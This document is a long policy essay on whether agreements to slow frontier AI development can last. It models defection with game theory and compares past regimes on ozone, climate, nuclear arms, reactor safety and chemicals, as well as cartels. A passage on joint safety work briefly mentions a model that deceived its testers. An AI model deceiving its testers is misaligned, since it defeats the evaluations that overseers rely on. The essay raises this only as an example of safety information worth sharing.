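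Successful cooperation can also make the danger look exaggerated. Suppose the parties think there is a 50 percent chance that racing is dangerous and a 50 percent chance that it is harmless. If it is dangerous, racing would cause a serious accident in 40 percent of years, and their agreement cuts that risk to 5 percent. After three years without a serious accident, they should lower the probability that racing is dangerous only to 46 percent, because the agreement made accidents unlikely even if the danger is real. But if they forget to account for the agreement, they will lower it to 18 percent. Even an accident may not correct the mistake. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

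Outsiders gain when members hold back, since they can serve customers whom the members turn away. Barnett warns that researchers might move to countries that refuse to take part. A government that expects limits might also stockpile chips, which would make an agreement harder to enforce. Similar reasoning predicts that countries will weaken their climate targets when their trading partners set strong ones, but Rowan found no sign of this. Holding back may be riskier in AI, though. A steelmaker that gains sales from a neighbor's carbon rules cannot use them to shut the neighbor out of the industry for good, but many people in AI expect the winner of the race to be able to do something like that.

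Joint safety work can help rivals catch up. Evaluators who examine how a company trains its models, as Amodei proposes, learn things that would be valuable to its competitors. A leak would narrow the company's lead and make its competitors more eager to race. The harm depends on what the companies share. An account of how a model deceived its testers can help other companies avoid the same failure without revealing much about how to build a stronger model.

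An agreement that appears to serve its members can lose public consent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the race dangerous, but objects to an industry that polices itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Such suspicions matter because the companies need governments to permit and enforce their agreement, and elected officials have little reason to do so if voters see it as a cartel.

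### Which feedback runs faster

For the two companies discussed earlier, *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1. Their discount factor is 0.8, and a defection goes unanswered for two six-month periods. Rivals outside the agreement are catching up, which raises *T* by 1 each year.

| | *T* | *L* | Smallest *d* that sustains the agreement | Result when *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | Holds |
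| After one year | 6 | 2 | 0.77 | Holds |
| After two years | 7 | 2 | 0.82 | Fails |
| After two years, with faster detection | 7 | 1 | 0.67 | Holds |

For the first year and a half, an outsider would see two companies complying fully. But with a detection lag of two periods, the agreement holds only while *T* is at most about 6.6, and *T* passes that level after 19 months. If inspectors have meanwhile learned through cooperation to catch a defection within one period, the agreement holds until *T* passes 11, six years from the start. Whether cooperation survives past 19 months therefore depends on whether detection improves before then. If it improves a few months too late, the companies are already racing, and under a grim trigger they never return to cooperation.

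Small changes in the other quantities can also determine whether the agreement survives. When *T* is 7 and the lag is still two periods, cheaper compliance that raises *R* from 3 to 3.2 is just enough to save it. But if the agreement has survived to this point only because each company expects accidents in a race to reduce its payoff by 1 per period, it fails as soon as the companies stop believing in the danger.

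This example assumes that the companies judge each period as if its payoffs would last. If both could predict that the agreement would fail in 19 months, they would have a reason to race from the start, as they would if they knew when the race would end. An agreement may therefore fail sooner when everyone can predict its erosion than when nobody notices it.

The feedbacks that erode cooperation tend to take effect before those that sustain it. Outsiders begin to catch up on the first day of restraint, but inspectors need months to get access and learn what to look for. If restraint and inspection begin on the same day, members lose part of their lead while the inspectors are still learning.

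### How far the lead limits pacing

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies. This argument depends on the first of these feedbacks that erode cooperation. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei writes that if American companies slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

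The argument assumes that Chinese companies will keep going at full speed whatever American companies do. Slowing down then uses up the American lead. If American companies run at half speed, a six-month lead lasts twelve months. At three-quarters speed, it lasts two years. Either way, American companies reach any given capability at most six months later than they would have without pacing.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, estimated that the American lead was "at least several months", and argued that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. On these figures, the present lead probably allows only part of the delay Amodei wants. The rest would require a longer lead or a slowdown in China. The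 usable delay is also shorter than the lead itself, because the temptation to race grows as the lead shrinks, and a company would probably give in before its rivals drew level.

Parrack replies that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not the lead that Amodei and others are measuring. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. At that rate, American companies that had used up a six-month lead could rebuild it in about seven months. Even if the two countries' AI were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as much of it in its economy and armed forces.

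This reply depends on export controls, which keep advanced chips out of China. The comparison between companies would also look worse if China pooled its computing power and American companies did not. Parrack considers both objections.

Parrack also thinks the lead in months may be an illusion, because China could distill or steal American models and make up much of the gap overnight. Slowing down would give American companies time to improve their security. It would also stretch Amodei's budget to the extent that Chinese companies advance by copying American models. They would have less to copy, so each month of pacing would use up less than a month of the lead.

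In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what it means to lead, since a country could lead on some capabilities and trail on others. Bauschard also asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and engineering talent matter too. If a marginal advantage would not lead to domination, overspending the budget would be less dangerous than Amodei fears.

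An American slowdown might also lead China to slow down. Even if China slowed down less, that would help a lot. If American companies run at half speed and Chinese companies at three-quarters speed, a six-month lead lasts two years and allows a one-year delay, which is the lower end of what Amodei hopes for.

The first reactions to Amodei's essay were not promising, but they are a poor test of whether China would answer restraint with restraint. No American company had yet slowed down in response to the essay, which also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported Beijing's hostile response. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Chinese state media called the proposal a containment strategy, while European governments said that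 halting AI was not an option.

Some of the measures that would protect the lead therefore also make reciprocity less likely. Anthropic's *2028* argues instead that engagement with China on safety has the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. The model by Roussel and colleagues, described in the previous section, counts against this, because a state that is further behind has to fear catastrophe more before it will match a pause. A large lead might still help in other ways, such as by making American companies willing to offer more. The two approaches differ mainly on whether the lead or the restraint does more to bring China to an agreement, and the evidence so far does not settle this.

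### How delay weakens governments' ability to restrain AI

Companies may hold back for as long as their lead lasts, but governments may later want to force them to hold back for longer. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments are gradually losing the ability to do so.

*The Closing Window* starts from a plan in which governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make this plan harder to carry out. Five are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse, and four are reversible.

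The five that are almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability, and estimates of the rate range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 3-fold, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. At 60-fold, it would need fewer than 30, and inspectors would have little chance of finding it.

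Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments cannot be sure of getting rid of it. Training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody has found a way for a developer to prove that it has deleted them all. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can also run on a few, so governments would have to watch far more machines to prevent its use than to prevent its training.

Hardware is easier to control for now, because a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and relatively few large data centers hold most of them. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading the chips more widely, and Barnett thinks this would be difficult to undo. Political conditions can worsen too. As people, businesses and armies come to depend on AI, limits on it require greater sacrifices, and AI companies have more money to lobby against those limits.

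Barnett adds that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is. The paper therefore recommends steps that cost relatively little today, such as tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, and making companies report their models' capabilities and any incidents.

Most of this decay would happen without any agreement, so cooperation is not undermining itself here, but an agreement can slow the decay or speed it up. If companies agree to do less research on making models more capable, they also delay the improvements that would make dangerous training possible on small, hidden clusters. If they agree only to train more slowly while selling existing models as fast as they can, society keeps growing more dependent on AI, and the companies gain more power to resist later limits. Barnett would still let people use existing models under a restraint regime, because people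 would then give up less and accept restraint more easily.

Waiting has some advantages. Chip-monitoring tools are still immature, and governments do not yet know how to tell which capabilities are too dangerous, so later rules might be better targeted. Further incidents could also increase political support for restraint, even as it becomes technically harder to impose. The argument against waiting applies mainly to plans that rely on monitoring chips. Barnett acknowledges that rules based on legal liability or company reporting would depend much less on such monitoring, though they would also give less assurance of safety. None of this is a reason to delay tracking chips, which gets harder as they spread.

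## Comparing with the record of earlier regimes

AI agreements are too young to show whether the feedbacks in the previous section are as strong in practice as in theory. Agreements about ozone, nuclear weapons, reactors and chemical plants have run for decades, long enough for their members' incentives to change. But their record is easy to misread, because a treaty with full compliance may have required almost nothing of its members.

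### Why good compliance can mislead

By the early 1990s, a group of political scientists and international lawyers had found that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violators. They concluded that enforcement matters little and attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or economic upheaval. They recommended clearer rules and technical help.

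Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept the finding but reject the conclusion, because states choose what to attempt and seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. The paper's example is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She goes to concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and in a neighboring district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that an orchestra that rarely rehearses will choose easier music.

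Depth, the equivalent of musical difficulty, is how far an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because parties gain more by cheating on them. In one of the paper's examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to end the deal forever sustains a cut of only about 37 percent.

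The condition for cooperation used earlier shows why compliance figures cannot reveal any of this. Suppose each of two parties holds back by an amount *x*. This costs it *x*² and is worth 4*x* to the other party. Then *R* is 4*x* − *x*², *T* is 4*x* and *P* is 0, so the condition becomes

d^L ≥ x/4.

The best agreement for both sides sets *x* at 2. With a detection lag of one period, they can sustain it only if their discount factor is at least 0.5. A pair with a discount factor of 0.4 can sustain at most 1.6, and a pair with 0.2 at most 0.8. If each pair signs the deepest agreement it can sustain, both comply perfectly, though the first pair holds back twice as much as the second.

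Defenders of weak agreements reply that shallow commitments can deepen. They recommend admitting almost every country, asking for little at first, deciding by near-unanimity and avoiding coercion. As members talk and share information, they come to want more cooperation than they did when they joined. Hale has similar hopes for the Paris Agreement.

*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) tested this idea on fifty environmental agreements. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions beyond nonbinding arbitration, and only ten specified a sanction or a procedure for imposing one. Agreements that had changed behavior more tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74. Fourteen agreements had followed the loose approach, and nearly a third of those had achieved nothing. The typical loose agreement had also achieved less than the typical agreement among seven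 that began with fewer countries and stricter enforcement. Membership in those seven grew by an average of 308 percent.

These results make gradual deepening look unreliable, although most of the loose agreements did achieve something. The results do not show that enforcement causes depth. Downs calls the depth scores crude, and they count all the change in behavior since signing, whatever caused it. Countries that already wanted to cut pollution may also have been more willing to accept penalties.

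Growing membership can also cause problems. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* considers whether the world trade regime, which works by consensus, became less effective as more countries joined. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1998) explains why founders might prefer to admit members in sequence, according to how much cooperation each wants.

### Four things to observe

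Compliance should be judged together with an agreement's depth. If an agreement demands more over the years and its members still comply, they are probably keeping promises they would once have refused to make. This pattern is the best outward sign that cooperation has become self-sustaining. To estimate depth, an observer can compare the agreement's requirements with conditions at signing or with the trend before signing. Both comparisons exaggerate depth when the parties were already changing course.

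Membership matters because outsiders can profit from members' restraint. The useful measure of membership is the members' share of the regulated activity, since a climate treaty with 150 members covers little of the world's emissions if the largest emitters stay out.

One of the four measures is how much a member would lose by quitting now, compared with what it would have lost at the start. The loss may include markets, money, or information about a rival. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because often nobody has tried to leave. But it may give the earliest warning, because it can shrink while depth, membership and compliance all look healthy.

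A change in any of the four is a feedback only if the agreement caused it, so each case below requires a guess about what would have happened without the agreement.

### Ozone and climate

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Analytics* charts how quickly countries signed up and follows five amendments, from London in 1990 to Kigali in 2016. The Kigali amendment covers chemicals that had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. Every member of the United Nations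 has joined the protocol.

Substitutes for CFCs made the tightening affordable. Downs notes that America's main CFC producers developed them quickly as evidence of the danger mounted, which gave large firms such as DuPont a reason to lobby for a treaty. The treaty then strengthened that interest, because once governments had promised to phase out CFCs, makers of substitutes had a guaranteed market and gained whenever tighter rules restricted competitors still selling CFCs.

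Trade restrictions raised the cost of staying outside the protocol. ECOLEX's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records that, starting a year after the protocol took effect, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members. Such a ban would have cost an outsider little when there were few members, but it closed off most of the world market by the time most large economies had joined. Each new member therefore gave the remaining outsiders more reason to join, as in the tipping example in the previous section.

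Poorer countries needed a different incentive to join. The protocol let them delay their cuts as long as they used no more than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. In 1990, members also created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. If both had stayed out, growth in their refrigerator industries could have undone much of what the other countries achieved.

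Some producers did cheat: in 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and researchers later used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A delay of about six years in detecting violations would undermine many agreements, but most producers here had little to gain by cheating because substitutes were available and fairly cheap.

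Downs and colleagues class the Montreal Protocol as shallow. They cite research suggesting that polluters were ready to make the early cuts voluntarily, and point out that most of the reductions came before ratification. But firms may have been preparing for a treaty they expected, so the timing does not prove that the treaty was shallow. The criticism also applies mainly to the first years. The later phase-outs in poorer countries are harder to explain without the treaty's fund and trade rules. Still, substitutes kept getting cheaper, so the headline cuts probably make each amendment look more demanding than it was.

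Some of the causes came from outside the regime. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, before the treaty existed, and a few companies made most of the world's CFCs.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 took a similar approach to greenhouse gases but did not deepen. It required industrial countries to cut emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, in the years 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave. Every country that stayed bound by its target for those years met it, counting purchased allowances. But this was an example of the orchestra problem, because emissions in Russia and much of eastern Europe had collapsed along with their economies in the early 1990s, which made their targets very easy to meet.

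Countries faced little penalty for leaving the Kyoto Protocol. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period. Japan and Russia both refused new targets, though neither had missed its first. The protocol did not restrict trade with countries outside it, and it set no targets for developing countries. Chinese emissions overtook America's in the mid-2000s, so the targets covered a shrinking share of global emissions. Fossil fuels were also far harder to replace than CFCs, so trade restrictions alone might not have changed the outcome.

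### Nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear forces through a series of treaties over half a century.

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Froze the number of missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Restricted defenses against missiles | United States left in 2002 |
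| SALT II | 1979 | Capped launchers and bombers | Never took legal effect; United States abandoned its limits in 1986 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Russia suspended its part in 2023; expired in 2026 |

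The early agreements were shallow. Downs and colleagues point out that when SALT I froze launchers, the United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. START I was much deeper on paper, with cuts of about 30 percent in missiles and bombers and 40 percent in warheads. But the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing it, and a poorer Russia might have scrapped many of the weapons anyway.

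Verification improved as the treaties deepened. Satellites, which were developed independently of arms control, let each side count the other's launchers without visiting them. The INF Treaty and START I added on-site inspections, and New START allowed up to 18 a year. Officials on both sides learned what normal operations at the other's bases looked like. A country that left a treaty would then lose that information as well as the limits on the other side's weapons.

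Much of this benefit had disappeared before the last treaty ended. The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. When Russia suspended its participation three years later, during its war in Ukraine, it gave up much less than it would have in 2019.

The treaties also depended on one another. Limits on missile defense made it safer to reduce offensive weapons, since neither side had to worry that the other could shoot down its remaining missiles. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia declared itself free of START II, a further arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect. This damage came from an American decision to build missile defenses, and that decision was not a result of the success of earlier cuts.

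China's position is the best candidate for a feedback that weakened the regime. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Six hundred warheads equal a tenth of the START I ceiling but nearly two-fifths of the New START ceiling, although the treaties counted only some of each side's weapons. A third power's arsenal matters more to the two largest powers as they cut their own. The United States now wants China in any new deal, but China has little reason to accept limits while it is so far behind. The treaties made China's buildup a bigger obstacle to renewal, though they probably did not cause it.

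New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so everyone knew it would end in February 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow offered to keep the main provisions for a time and that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement including China. In February, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, and saw little agreement on what should follow. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms-control talks.

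New START took effect in 2011 with working inspections and with the INF Treaty still in force. Even under those conditions, it would have been hard to sustain through a major war in Europe in which the United States was arming Russia's opponent. Outside shocks therefore seem to have caused most of the unravelling, and decades of practice in verification did not make the regime strong enough to withstand them.

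### Two industries that policed themselves

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. No operator could protect itself just by running its own reactors well, because another accident anywhere might turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

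INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with everyone else's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, backs up this peer pressure. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice chose to show the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then made its own inspection each time, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

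Some of INPO's effects probably strengthened it. Its inspectors gained experience, and a company that had spent heavily on safety had more to lose from another company's carelessness. Good operation also paid for itself through higher output. The average American reactor produced about 56 percent of its maximum output in 1980 and about 88 percent in 2000. INPO was not the only cause of this increase, since the regulator also became stricter and some plants passed to more experienced owners.

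INPO also had advantages that came from outside. King and Lenox, citing Rees, point out that it had few members and that government regulation limited competition among them, so a company lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets and some operators began to compete. INPO survived, which suggests that limited competition mattered more for starting it than for keeping it going.

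The chemical industry had a similar reputation problem. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found that they appear in industries the public does not trust to control themselves. The American chemical industry's main trade association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

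Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but required no specific reduction in pollution. Members graded their own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

King and Lenox tested whether this worked using the emissions data that companies must report to the federal government. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much pollution to expect from each facility, given its size and line of business. A facility that emitted more than expected got a worse score. They compared how fast the scores of members and non-members improved.

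The firms that joined were larger and better known, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each firm only with itself over time. But this test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The data therefore give good reason to doubt that membership helped, and weaker reason to think it did harm.

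Industry-wide toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention toward companies outside it. Membership could also hide weak performers by making them look like the other members. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the underlying problem is that the whole industry often suffers when one firm fails to do its part.

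Yet the program was not visibly collapsing. Dirty firms were not rushing to join, and clean ones were not leaving to protect their reputations. It resembled a shallow treaty more than a decaying one, and outside pressure later changed it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the study itself with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

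Sanctions are the obvious difference between the two industries, but what the members were protecting may matter as much. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch. Chemical companies, as King and Lenox observe, were protecting a shared reputation, and a trade association can defend that by changing what people think of pollution instead of getting its members to pollute less. Reactor operators also had a reputation to protect, but a publicity campaign could not have hidden another meltdown.

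### How far the comparison carries

These regimes are famous because of how they turned out, so they are a poor sample, and any success rate calculated from them would be meaningless. They also differ in too many ways for five cases to show which features mattered. The Montreal Protocol had cheap substitutes, trade restrictions and a fund for poorer countries, while Kyoto lacked at least the first two. Counting outside verification and a small membership as well, there are five features that could each be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations.

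Downs studied a broader sample of fifty environmental agreements, but the United States had signed all of them and all were still in force. Because the sample excludes treaties that had already collapsed, it can help explain why some surviving agreements achieve more than others, but it provides little evidence about why agreements collapse.

A change within a single regime is often better evidence, because more of the background stays the same. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to stop oil tankers from dumping oily water at sea by limiting how much they could discharge. Tankers exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978, governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, which inspectors could see in port. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues cite research that found almost perfect compliance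 with the new rule, even though the tanks were expensive. The same industry behaved very differently under the two rules, but we can't tell which change mattered more, because the reform both made violations easier to detect and raised the penalty for them.

A single case can also disprove a sweeping claim. The Montreal Protocol started with modest demands and deepened for decades, while New START lapsed without a replacement despite strict limits and years of successful inspections.

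The record of earlier regimes is more useful for suggesting which mechanisms to look for in AI cooperation than for predicting whether an agreement will last. Few of these regimes faced a temptation to defect as large as the chance of winning a race permanently. Cartels are a closer match in the number of members and the rivalry between them.

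## Allowing for a small number of developers

A pact among AI developers resembles a cartel in that a few rivals agree to hold back something each could profitably sell. Economists have theories about how the number of members affects a cartel, and they can test them against a long record of real ones. How far this work applies to AI depends first on the number of developers.

### How concentrated the frontier is

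The usual short list of developers is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, whose leaders endorsed slower development in September 2026. A longer list would add Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that those three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers share safety information, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not SpaceXAI. Adding six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of copying US models, also in September 2026, brings the total to thirteen.

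The leading developers are based in even fewer countries. All seven companies on the Western list are American, and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified in 2026 that foreign models were four to six months behind. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, which suggests a wider gap in resources than in models. In an earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their sample of large AI clusters and China had 15 percent.

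Fewer companies supply AI chips than use them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Three firms make almost all the high-speed memory that goes with the chips. Because the supply depends on so few companies, export rules can affect who reaches the frontier.

### What a small group gains

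The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument about group size in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member of a group bears the full cost of its own contribution but gets only a share of the benefit, and that share is larger in a smaller group. Suppose a company gives up 3 to test more carefully, and this saves the whole industry from losses worth 12. If there are two equal companies, each saves 6, so either would test alone. With four, each saves 3, so a company that tests alone breaks even. With twelve, each saves only 1, so no company tests without an agreement.

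Members of a small group also notice when someone stops contributing. A wheat farmer can sell an extra ton without any other farmer finding out, but each of four AI companies can test the others' new models on the day of release. Internal training is much harder to see, so this advantage is weaker for limits on the pace of development than for limits on release.

Having few developers is not enough to secure cooperation. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none did, and suggests that none could be confident the others would follow.

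### The cartel condition

The textbook model of a cartel has *n* equal firms that sell the same product. Together they can earn a profit of *M* in each period by keeping the price high, so each gets *M/n*. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes all the customers, and nearly all of *M*, for one period. The others then cut their prices until nobody makes a profit. In the notation used earlier, *T* is *M*, *R* is *M/n* and *P* is 0. With a detection lag of one period, the condition for cooperation becomes

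d ≥ (M − M/n) / M = 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Smallest *d*, lag of 1 | Smallest *d*, lag of 2 | Largest chance of a finish per period, lag of 1, if *b* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 13 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 |

The last column uses the earlier assumption that a company's discount factor combines its ordinary patience, *b*, with the chance that the race ends for good. A group of four companies could sustain the agreement if they put that chance at 20 percent every six months, but a group of thirteen could not, even at 5 percent.

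These figures apply only partly to AI. A price-cutter can win every customer, but an AI company that breaks a pact has too few chips to serve the whole market, which lowers *T*. A price war wipes out the cheater's advantage, whereas a lead in AI may outlast the agreement, which raises *P*. *R* differs most. Cartel members divide a fixed profit, so each new member leaves less for the others, but if slower development makes a catastrophe less likely, every company gets the full benefit, however many there are. Each additional developer therefore probably makes pacing harder by less than the model implies.

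### How long cartels last

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the evidence on real cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Across the studies they covered, cartels lasted about five years on average, but many fell apart within a year, while others lasted for a decade or more.

Cheating was a smaller problem than the theory suggests. Levenstein and Suslow found that some cartels did break up over cheating or poor monitoring, but the biggest challenges were the entry of new competitors and the need to renegotiate when conditions changed. For example, a firm whose costs had fallen would want a larger share than it had originally accepted, and the dispute could end in a price war. The cartels that survived tended to have an organization that could adjust the terms. They also found no simple relationship between an industry's concentration and how long its cartels lasted,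 which is another reason not to rely heavily on the formula.

Their later study of modern international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels were less likely to collapse if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, and more likely to collapse if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Retaliation may not have caused the collapses, since cartels with more cheating also have more reason to retaliate. Still, the finding counts against relying on a threat to race forever.

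Five years would be more than enough for Amodei, who wants to gain an extra year or two. But AI companies' relative positions change within months, so they would have to renegotiate far more often than most cartels did. The sample is also skewed toward cartels that were exposed or that operated legally in the open, which may differ from those that stayed hidden.

### What a small group loses

If one of twenty equal companies leaves a pact, the other nineteen still control 95 percent of the industry's capability and may prefer to keep the pact. With only four companies, the one that leaves takes a quarter of the capability with it, and the remaining three have to fear that it will win. If each of the four has a 10 percent chance each year of leaving for its own reasons, such as a new owner or a funding crisis, the chance that at least one leaves is 34 percent in the first year and 57 percent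 over two years.

Olson saw a related problem in markets. When a group needs nearly everyone to take part, any member can hold out for special terms. In a four-company pact, each company could demand an exemption for its most profitable product, and the others might have to give in.

A company can also gain more by leaving a small group than a large one. Suppose coming first is worth 20 more than losing, and a company racing alone is three times as likely to come first as each company that holds back.

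| Companies | Chance of winning if all hold back | Chance if racing alone | Expected gain from racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 33% | 60% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 20% | 43% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5% | 14% | 1.7 |

In the price model, the temptation to defect grows with every new member, but here it shrinks once there are more than three, because a company that races alone against many others will still probably lose. A small number of developers is therefore less reassuring if one expects a decisive winner than if one expects AI to remain an ordinary, if very profitable, market.

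### When it is dangerous to know a rival's progress

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how the number of teams racing to build AI affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team does, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much the teams hate to see one another win.

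Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *g*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *g* to overtake, so winning is worth about *s* − *g* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than *g/e*. The leader sets *s* to *g/e*, or to 1 if *g/e* is higher, so it takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead.

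If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team picks a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. No team cuts its safety to almost nothing, because none can tell that it is in a close race. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster for two teams is 50 percent if they don't know any team's capability and 67 percent if they know both. For five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. More teams raise the danger in both cases, but knowing capabilities adds more danger when there are few teams.

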